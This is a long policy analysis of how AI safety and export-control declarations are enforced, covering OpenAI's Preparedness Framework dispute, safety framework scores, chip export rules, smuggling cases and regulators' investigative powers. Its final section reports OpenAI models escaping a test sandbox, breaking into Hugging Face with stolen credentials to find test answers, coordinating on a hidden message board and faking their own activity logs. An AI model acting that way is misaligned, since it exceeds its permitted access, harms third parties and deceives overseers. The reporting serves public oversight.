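OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a table with columns for capabilities, the harms they might cause and the safeguards required. At High cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment" and sets no further condition. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the harm column, in a sentence about models that could get around OpenAI's own controls. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction,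 a series of actions long enough for something like a serious cyberattack.

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, relied on the safeguards column. It argued that High cybersecurity capability was enough to trigger the requirement and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. OpenAI had already called its own wording "ambiguous" in the system card and promised to clarify what it meant.

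The framework's text favours the Midas Project's reading. Another table in the framework lists long-range autonomy separately and, as a potential response, requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any autonomous model that is High in any category. The cybersecurity clause would add very little to this on OpenAI's reading, whereas on the Midas Project's reading each clause serves a separate purpose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong forum post from April 2025, ten months before the dispute, also says the clause requires misalignment safeguards at High, but qualifies this with "probably".

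Whether the model had long-range autonomy is harder to settle. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks on a computer's command line, along with the judgement of its own experts. The card contains evidence for both sides:

- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still producing new findings on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. OpenAI itself wrote that simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
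- Irregular, a security company, gave the model a set of challenges that require planning and running multi-stage attacks. It solved none of them.

If the rule did apply, OpenAI probably broke it. The company monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and conceded in the system card that such monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

To win a case over the framework, California's attorney general would have to show that the clause applied to a model without long-range autonomy, or that this model had such autonomy. The state would also have to prove that OpenAI's internal use was "large-scale", a term with no numerical threshold, and that the safeguards fell short of the High standard. A case over a false statement would be even harder to win because OpenAI published its interpretation on the day of release, which is good evidence that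 it believed what it wrote.

Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and the state could ask a judge to treat OpenAI's framework the same way. But a framework is not a contract, and judges are reluctant to impose penalties under an unclear rule. I can't be sure which principle a judge would follow, and neither could a company's lawyers, which gives both sides a reason to avoid court.

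The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action appears to have followed. The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that these models had worked on their own for days and asked where the safeguards were this time. Other experts thought the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether they had. Johnston acknowledged that the framework's wording left room for dispute, because one route to Critical requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels".

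At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has "specified" safeguards and security standards that would be good enough. Read literally, this lets the company resume once it has written the standards down. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its Astra model might be Critical. It had paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, while some work on Astra continued under stricter security. An outsider can't tell from this whether OpenAI obeyed the halt clause, decided that preliminary evidence did not trigger it, or had already specified the standards. By early September, OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026).

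### How much the frameworks promise

OpenAI's framework is one of the more detailed ones. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the process, and each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total. Scores on each criterion range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and a commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". One or two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

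Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers scored internal audit, done by independent staff within the company, separately from external audit and review.

| Company | Overall | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 75% |
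| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 50% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% |

Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. G42, an Emirati company, scored highest on external audit because it promised a yearly check of its compliance with its framework. Anthropic promised a similar review about once a year but limited it to whether the company followed its procedures. OpenAI committed to outside checks of its security and safeguards, but not of its compliance with the framework as a whole. None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

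These numbers call for some caution because the researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped G42 write its framework, and they chose a deliberately demanding benchmark. They scored what companies had promised in one document, so a careful company with a short framework would do badly. A company could also score well and then ignore its promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its evaluation results.

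The low scores still matter for enforcement, because an attorney general can only enforce what the framework contains. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. The laws may encourage this vagueness, since a company that replaces "severe" with a number gives the state a standard to enforce and can increase its own liability.

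### Changing the rule before it binds

Companies can also weaken a framework when a promise becomes inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework. In version 2.0, one threshold for AI that speeds up AI research referred to doubling the pace of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 refers only to "substantially accelerating" it from historical rates. In version 2.0, the company promised that it "will" update its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe) through further testing. In version 3.0, it "may" do so if it considers an update necessary. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and allowed itself to justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models.

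xAI's case is more troubling because of the timing. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which came out in July, scored above the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final version, in August, had no such thresholds. The company may have concluded that they were badly chosen, but it didn't explain the change. SB 53 took effect the following January, by which time there was no threshold left for xAI to breach.

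Under the state laws, a developer can change its safety framework without anyone's approval if it publishes the change and its justification within 30 days. Neither law sets a standard for the justification, so a company could give a poor reason and still comply. The rule does at least make undisclosed changes unlawful and give critics a dated explanation to challenge. Anthropic went further than the laws require in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally and published long arguments for the decision.

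A developer can also move its promises into a different document. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its obligations in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). It kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. If a court treats only the newer document as the statutory framework, breaking the older, more detailed one might not be a violation. A false statement about following the older one could still be unlawful, because the ban on false statements covers any statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

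### Who should write the rules

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in supports the argument that companies can adapt faster than legislators. Within weeks, it had expanded its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, with the aim of alerting staff within 30 minutes. The company estimates this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

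But OpenAI made these changes after an accident. Its earlier monitoring had not covered all the training and testing in which models used tools, and the company itself had judged those gaps tolerable. The new system is not a legal commitment unless OpenAI writes it into a framework that the law recognises, and OpenAI could later remove it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework "a living document".

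Competition can also weaken safety frameworks. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework left room to release a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have also tied some of their commitments to what other companies do. These clauses are understandable, since a company that holds back alone may lose business without making anyone safer. But together they allow one careless developer to lower the standard for several others without any of them breaking a promise.

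The scores suggest that flexibility is more useful in setting risk thresholds than in governance. On analysing risk, a company that matched the best existing commitment on every criterion would score only 39%, probably because nobody yet knows how to set good thresholds for dangerous abilities. Fixing them in law now would be a mistake. On governance, such a company would score 75%, while the median score is 20%. Some companies' frameworks already include measures such as outside audits and a named risk officer, which have a long history in banking and aviation. Lawmakers could require these measures of every large developer and still let companies set their own thresholds, provided that each company states what result would trigger each safeguard and how it will test for it.

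## Declarations about prohibited owners, customers and users

A safety framework covers a developer's own conduct, which its staff can observe. Export controls, by contrast, depend on sellers declaring that a deal involves no company on a government blacklist, no military user and no parent company in a restricted country. Sellers can say this honestly and still be wrong, because the facts are in another company's files, often abroad. New York's registration is simpler, since developers only have to name their own large owners.

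US export law defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller who ignores obvious warnings cannot plead ignorance. Sellers protect themselves by screening each buyer and keeping records of the checks.

### Screening a buyer

Suppose a data-centre company in Norway orders 2,000 Nvidia H200 chips from an American seller.

The seller first compares the names of the Norwegian company, its directors and its shipping agent with several government lists, above all the Entity List, which names foreign companies and organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Software does this in seconds, but it finds only buyers that use a name already on a list, and a smuggler can register a new company much faster than officials can add it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added 142 entries in the 2025 fiscal year, according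 to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*.

The seller then checks who owns the buyer. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) describes a loophole in the Entity List, which used to restrict the companies it named but not their subsidiaries. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed entities. If one listed entity held 30% of the Norwegian buyer and another held 25%, the seller would need a licence. A single listed owner with 49% would not trigger the rule. After trade talks with China, the bureau suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

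Advanced chips have a stricter ownership test. The seller needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. About two dozen countries are under one, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese company's Norwegian subsidiary therefore fails the test even if none of its owners is on a list.

Buyers also declare what the chips are for, and sellers judge whether that is plausible. In guidance from May 2025, the bureau told sellers to treat a data centre that trains AI models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A false statement about use is hard to detect, even by visiting the data centre, because the same chips can train a shopping assistant one week and a model for a navy the next.

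The last check is who will use the chips remotely. The Norwegian company could keep every chip in Norway and rent them by the hour to a laboratory in Shenzhen. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, quotes the bureau's earlier advice that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips as companies built data centres there to supply computing power to China. A seller could do the first three checks honestly and still supply a Chinese laboratory with computing power. Two rules issued in 2026 address remote use.

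### The January 2026 rule on selling chips to China

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

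TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. AMD's MI325X, at 20,919, is just under the limit.

An exporter that wants case-by-case review must make nine certifications. Most concern facts that only the buyer or its customers can know.

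| | What the exporter certifies or supplies | Who has the facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many of the chips it has shipped to commercial customers in the US, the chip's specifications, and the reason for any change to them | Exporter |
| 2 | That the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American users | Exporter, partly as a forecast |
| 3 | That China and Macau will have received no more than 50% of the processing power that US customers have received from the same chip | Exporter |
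| 4 | That the deal involves no military, military-intelligence or weapons use and no blacklisted party, and that no such party will get remote access | Buyer and its customers |
| 5 | A description of the buyer's procedures for checking its own customers | Buyer |
| 6 | A list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran | Buyer |
| 7 | If the buyer rents out computing power, that it will keep prohibited parties away from algorithms trained on the chips, and will not pass trained model weights to undisclosed users without permission | Buyer and its customers |
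| 8 | A description of the buyer's physical security | Buyer |
| 9 | That an independent laboratory will review every shipment before it leaves the US | Laboratory |

The laboratory tests only the chip. It confirms that processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of connections between chips are no higher than the application states. It may test a sample from each batch, and it chooses the sample itself. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the US, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in any party to the deal beyond its fee. The bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and exporters that used it then lose access to case-by-case review until they name another.

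The laboratory test is a good way to find out whether an exporter has shipped a better chip than it declared. But the chip's specifications are the part of the application that an exporter has the least opportunity to falsify, because chip makers publish them and customers would notice a large discrepancy. No independent party has to check who will use the chips.

The buyer's customer checks are the rule's main protection against misuse, and the exporter learns about them from the buyer. The exporter has to obtain a description of the procedures, but not evidence that the buyer has ever turned a customer away. It also "verifies" that the buyer and its customers keep their promises about rented computing power, through the buyer if necessary. The exporter may therefore accurately report a buyer's false statement to the bureau. The commitment on model weights is particularly hard to police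 because anyone with access can copy a file without leaving a shipping record.

The bureau has promised to "routinely confirm" the relevant parts of the certifications, "using any methods it deems appropriate", but did not say how many it would check or how often. It expected about 100 more licence applications a year and estimated that they would add 28.3 hours of form-filling in total across all exporters, or about 17 minutes per application. Filling in a form takes less time than investigating a buyer, but such a short estimate suggests that the bureau did not expect exporters to do much new work.

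### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The bureau's second rule, in force since 19 November, applies to data centres anywhere outside the US. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from restricted countries. National Law Review converts the threshold into hardware:

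- Nvidia H100 or H200: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips
- Nvidia B200: 334 chips
- Nvidia B300: 223 chips

If the Norwegian company puts its 2,000 H200s in one data centre, it can rent 757 of them to Chinese customers without triggering the rule. At the 35% utilisation assumed for the 100,000-chip cluster in the section on registration, those 757 chips would take about 12 years to perform 10^26 operations, the American threshold for a frontier model. The limit therefore allows ordinary business while preventing a Chinese developer from training a frontier model at any one foreign site.

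The bureau also counts separate data centres together if they are linked into a single pool of computing power. A customer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers, and every provider could truthfully say it was below the threshold. That would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips need fast connections, but it would work for running many copies of an existing model.

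Law firms describe how computing power counts toward the threshold differently. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to computing power for a single company from a restricted country, while Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) refers to companies in the plural. A data centre with ten Chinese customers, each renting 100 H200s, would be below the threshold under Katten's wording and above it under Holland & Knight's. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could settle the question in a revised rule.

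#### When a data centre will not answer

The rule's most useful feature is that a buyer's refusal to answer counts against the seller. To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, a seller must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether people or companies from restricted countries own or control any of the centre's customers. If the Norwegian company refuses to provide this information, perhaps because its contracts are confidential, the bureau presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller must then resolve the doubt before shipping or apply for a licence.

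A data centre's silence under the chip rule can stop a sale, unlike a missing quarterly summary under the state AI laws, so the data centre has a commercial reason to answer. The presumption does not help against a data centre that answers falsely. It will also be hard to apply to indirect customers. Holland & Knight explains that the bureau also counts computing power that a company from an unrestricted country uses to train models for a Chinese company. The Norwegian company would have to know what its customers do for their own customers.

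If the data centre starts providing more than the permitted amount to restricted companies after delivery, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if it took no part in the original purchase. Sellers that ship without a licence must warn buyers of this, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already over the permitted amount have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

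#### Five countries and a monthly report

Any sale of the same chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, whatever the buyer's customers do, because the bureau considers these countries likely places for smugglers to divert chips. Sales are exempt if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the US, so an American cloud company can still equip its own data centre in Malaysia. To use the exemption, the exporter must send the bureau a report by the first business day of the month after each transaction. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), the first reports were due on 1 December, 12 days after the rule took effect.

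Officials can compare the monthly reports with customs data and visits to data centres. However, the exemption depends on another declaration about ownership, and sellers file the reports, not the companies that run the data centres. The threshold for restricted customers still applies to American operators abroad.

The rule has other gaps. It does not cover data centres inside the US, because a chip that stays there has not been exported. A Chinese company can therefore still rent computing power in Virginia. The bureau also excludes computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products or videos. A supplier that relies on this exclusion must report the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it made. An inspector would need access to the customer's software to confirm that the chips are not used for anything else.

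Courts may have to decide whether the bureau had the authority to issue the rule. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it explicit power over remote access. The bureau now argues that part of the restriction has existed since 2023, because an older ban on exports "for an entity" from a restricted country covers a data centre if that entity uses more than half of the centre's computing power. It has invited companies that read the ban more narrowly to report themselves. Companies that followed the bureau's earlier advice have reason to feel badly treated.

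### The order to Anthropic

Developers can have millions of users and know little about most of them, whereas chip sellers usually have a manageable number of buyers. This is why the government's June order to Anthropic was so difficult to follow. According to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq (2026), the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the US.

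Screening by nationality is much harder than screening by location. Export law counts permanent residents and recognised refugees as US persons, so an internet or billing address doesn't show whether a user is one. An American bank's London office may employ US citizens, and a Californian start-up may employ engineers on work visas. Anthropic would have needed to know the immigration status of every user, including people who reach its models through another company's product. It said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, and switched the models off for everyone.

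On 26 June the department exempted a set of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos. Anthropic could apply a list of approved organisations because it only had to recognise the customers on it. The exemption did not cover Fable.

The legal basis was also weak. The bureau had advised in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, that remote access to software is not an export unless the provider transfers technology or source code. A company that used Fable and has employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In November the bureau dropped the Biden administration's rule on AI exports, including its control on model weights, so it has no general export rule requiring other developers to do what it demanded of Anthropic. A developer that wants to be ready for another such letter would have to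 verify its users' identities in advance, which would reduce their privacy.

### What researchers certify about foreign ties

American research funders also collect declarations from individual scientists that they are not in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars people in these programmes from working on federally funded research. The programmes offer money, titles or other benefits in exchange for something improper, such as transferring intellectual property without permission or hiding the arrangement from a funder. To meet the definition, the sponsor must also be connected with China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or with certain blacklisted organisations. Ordinary joint papers and conference visits do not count.

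Since 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of academic computer science, has required senior researchers to certify that they are not in such a programme, both when they apply and each year while they hold a grant. Their university certifies that it has told them about the rule and that they comply. Applicants also list their appointments and all their sources of research support, foreign and domestic, and certify that the list is complete. Universities separately report financial support of $50,000 or more from the four countries.

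Funders can check some of this remotely. If a scientist's papers list a second affiliation in Shenzhen or thank a Chinese grant agency, and the application mentions neither, the funder can ask the university to explain. The NSF has research-security staff who compare disclosures with public records, and its inspector general can open an investigation. Universities face penalties too. In 2023 Stanford paid $1.9 million to settle claims that it had left out foreign support for 12 faculty members in 16 grant proposals.

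The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, made the largest effort of this kind. From 2018 it wrote to universities about scientists whose applications seemed to omit foreign ties. By 2023, *Science* magazine reported, it had identified 246 scientists, and 103 of them had lost their jobs. Comparing documents can therefore find undeclared ties, but the agency chose whom to look at, so these figures are weak evidence of how common such ties are. Most of the scientists were Asian, and critics saw the effort as discriminatory. Criminal prosecutions were less successful. In January 2022 the Justice Department dropped its case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, after concluding that it could not prove the charges.

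A company laboratory that takes no federal research money makes none of these certifications, even if it is training the most capable models in the country.

### Visits to buyers abroad

Chips are physical objects, so the government can send officials to look for them, which is called an end-use check. In a pre-licence check, officials visit a proposed buyer before deciding on a licence. In a post-shipment verification, they confirm that the goods are where the exporter said they would be.

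Mondaq reports that the bureau completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, and that its officers at US embassies and consulates did about 88% of them. Only 54 were pre-licence checks, and the other 1,786 took place after shipment. The checks covered all kinds of controlled goods, including machine tools and aircraft parts as well as chips. A check after shipment can reveal that a server is missing, but the server may already be in China by then.

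The quality of the checks is a bigger problem than their number. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) found in May that inspectors had not submitted some of the evidence they collected to supervisors for review. Staff did not always open an investigative lead after an unfavourable check, so a buyer could fail an inspection without further consequences. The office also criticised the bureau's methods for choosing high-risk shipments. The bureau accepted four of the office's six recommendations.

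In a second audit, in June, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed open verifications in China and Hong Kong and found that the bureau's managers had not made sure they were carried out. Without those checks, the bureau had no way of knowing whether exporters' declarations about the shipments were accurate.

Money is part of the explanation. The congressional watchdog GAO found that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. Much of the recent increase went to enforcing controls on Russia and to a new office for technology supply chains. GAO also found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan. The two chip rules have since given it more certifications, reports and licence applications to check. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*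 (2025) explains that a law of August 2025 requires yearly reports on end-use checks and licences involving blacklisted companies, which should at least give Congress a clearer view of the results.

The State Department runs a similar programme for military exports and reports the results. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find continued problems* reports that more than a third of the cases the department closed in fiscal 2024 were unfavourable. The share fell to just under a third in 2025, according to the firm's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*. These rates show that checks aimed at suspicious buyers often find something wrong, but they would greatly overstate the problem among ordinary exporters because the department concentrates on suspicious transactions.

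### How chip smuggling came to light

By November 2026, the Justice Department under President Trump had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. Several of the investigations involve false declarations about the buyer.

Prosecutors announced the most elaborate case in March 2026. In the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they allege that a co-founder of an American server manufacturer and two associates arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. They say that the company signed papers stating that it was the end user, and that a shipping firm then repacked many of the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

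The manufacturer's compliance staff read those papers and also audited the buyer's warehouse in August 2025, but the servers had already gone. Prosecutors say the conspirators had filled the warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. When the Commerce Department planned its own inspection, they allegedly reused some of the replicas, and security cameras filmed them moving serial-number stickers with a hair dryer. The defendants have not been convicted, and the announcement does not state how investigators first learned of the scheme. If the allegations are true, the buyer's declaration and an on-site count were both wrong. An inspector could have exposed the replicas by choosing a few servers and switching them on.

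Other defendants allegedly used simpler methods. The Justice Department accuses three people of ordering 750 servers for about $170 million in a Thai company's name in October 2023 while intending the chips for China. A list search would probably not have flagged the buyers' names. In Florida, the department charged four people over Nvidia chips that they allegedly sent to China between 2023 and 2025.

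Regulators learn of some violations because companies report themselves. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) describes how Exyte, a German engineering company, disclosed that its Shanghai business had supplied more than 800 items to a blacklisted Chinese chip maker. Exyte paid $1.5 million, when the maximum penalty was more than $5 million. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, paid about $252 million for shipping machines to the same Chinese group through South Korea. The group had been on the Entity List since 2020, so a name search would have found it. Applied Materials wrongly believed that assembling the machines in South Korea exempted them from the licence requirement.

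The government's own monitoring prompted the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre operator. According to the Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), the Commerce Department opened the investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. It requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

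The Trump administration did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection and shortly after a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said other agencies had wanted to add it for months, CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal* reported. A Malaysian subsidiary with a different name, Speedmatrix, kept receiving Nvidia chips for eight months after Megaspeed went on the "no sell" list, according to a New York Times investigation cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission for the shipments, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In early December, prosecutors sent Nvidia subpoenas for information about Megaspeed,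 The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe* reported.

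## Document demands, investigations and insiders

Prosecutors subpoenaed Nvidia because it had the records of its dealings with Megaspeed. Officials who doubt an AI developer's safety claims also depend on the company for evidence, since it holds the test logs, the internal messages and often the model itself. European lawmakers gave the Commission powers designed to obtain this material. American states mostly rely on subpoena powers that predate the AI laws, and they need someone to tell them where to look.

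### What the European Commission can demand

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act set out the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Its AI Office starts with a request for information, a formal demand for documents and answers. According to Mondaq (2026), the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn the company about fines. Ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer carries the same maximum fine as breaking the underlying rule. A company's lawyers may write the reply, but the company remains responsible for any errors in it.

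A document request can turn a vague declaration into a specific one. If a developer says it ran its biological-weapons tests but skipped half of them, the AI Office can ask for each test's name, date and raw results. The developer then has to admit the omission or risk a fine by sending an incomplete answer or forging the missing results. However, officials have to know what to ask for, and they will often have only the company's own documents to go on.

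If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The company must give the evaluators access, which can mean an ordinary connection to the model or, if they need it, the source code. An evaluation could show that a model helps with biological weapons, but not whether the developer checked for this before release.

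Under Article 93 the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding.

None of the three articles lets officials search a developer's offices. According to Mondaq, however, the AI Office can interview people and inspect the premises when it investigates an AI system that a company has built on its own model. It could apparently visit OpenAI to investigate ChatGPT, but would have to write to the company for documents about the underlying model.

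Businesses that build on another company's model can also start a case. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) invites them to report suspected breaches. These customers can't see a developer's safety tests, but they will notice if the technical documentation it must give them is missing or wrong.

### The first European requests

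On 29 August 2026, 27 days after gaining these powers, the AI Office sent two sets of requests. In one set, on safety and security, it asked how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, whether independent outsiders evaluate the models, and how developers monitor them after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

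The question about outside evaluators is well chosen because the Code of Practice excuses a developer that can't find a suitable one. A developer that has relied on this exception will presumably now have to explain what it did to find an evaluator.

The other set of letters went to the 30-odd companies without training-data summaries, which had also not taken part in the AI Office's informal compliance dialogues. The office asked them to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. This fits the European Commission's preference for trying informal dialogue before sending formal letters.

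The Commission does not appear to have announced a finding, a model evaluation or a fine from either set of requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* says that a request for information is not a finding of a breach. The training-data requests should produce results first, because an official can see whether a summary exists, while judging a developer's security takes an expert and probably several more rounds of questions.

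### How cases start in the American states

California and New York did not set up routine inspections. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and quarterly summaries through its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, but SB 53 does not let the office demand the documents behind them. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the office. New York's DIGIT office has stronger formal powers because it can ask for further information and make rules.

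DIGIT, which got its first full-time employee only in September, will charge its costs to the developers it supervises. As a rough example, 20 staff at $200,000 each, including overheads, would cost $4 million a year. Five developers sharing the bill equally would each pay $800,000, or 0.16% of the law's revenue threshold for a large company. Cost is therefore a poor reason to keep the office small. Hiring people who can judge a model evaluation will be harder than funding them, because the developers want the same people and can pay them far more.

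The attorneys general do the substantive investigating. California's attorney general can subpoena documents and testimony before filing a lawsuit and ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. But an attorney general needs a reason to open a case, and without inspections the reason has to come from a tip, a news report or the company itself. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was a tip based on OpenAI's public documents, and it led to no publicly known case.

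### What federal testers see before a release

The June 2026 executive order lets developers voluntarily give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Refusing access could still be unwise after the export control order against Anthropic. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

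Government testers can check some of what a developer declares. If a company states that its model can't carry out long cyberattacks, testers can give the model such tasks and compare the results with the claim. Federal evaluators did something similar with GPT-5.3-Codex, and their findings were among the best evidence against OpenAI's view that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

Testers cannot learn from access to a model whether the developer followed its safety framework, how well it guards the weights or what its own staff do with the model. The scheme also depends on a planned release. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which a check before release would not have covered.

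The public learns little from the scheme. In early November, *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Readers therefore cannot compare a developer's transparency report with a federal result unless the developer publishes that result.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face, the victim, discovered the most important case so far. On 16 July, it disclosed that it had detected and shut down a break-in to its systems by an autonomous AI agent. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible and called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident".

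KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the only way out of the sandbox, the isolated computing environment for the test, was an internal service that fetched software packages from public repositories. The models found a previously unknown flaw in this service, gained wider privileges and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and used stolen credentials, among other methods, to get in.

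Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents exploited two flaws in the software that processes datasets, one that exposed credentials and another that let them run their own code. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to hacking tests.

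OpenAI's first announcement was voluntary and left a lot out. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what outsiders still needed to know, including how secure the sandbox was, how long OpenAI took to notice the escape and whether it had seen earlier warnings.

OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, published an independent report that month. According to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, the report found that about 1,200 agents discovered a hidden message board, some 700 joined the attack, and agents faked parts of their own activity logs.

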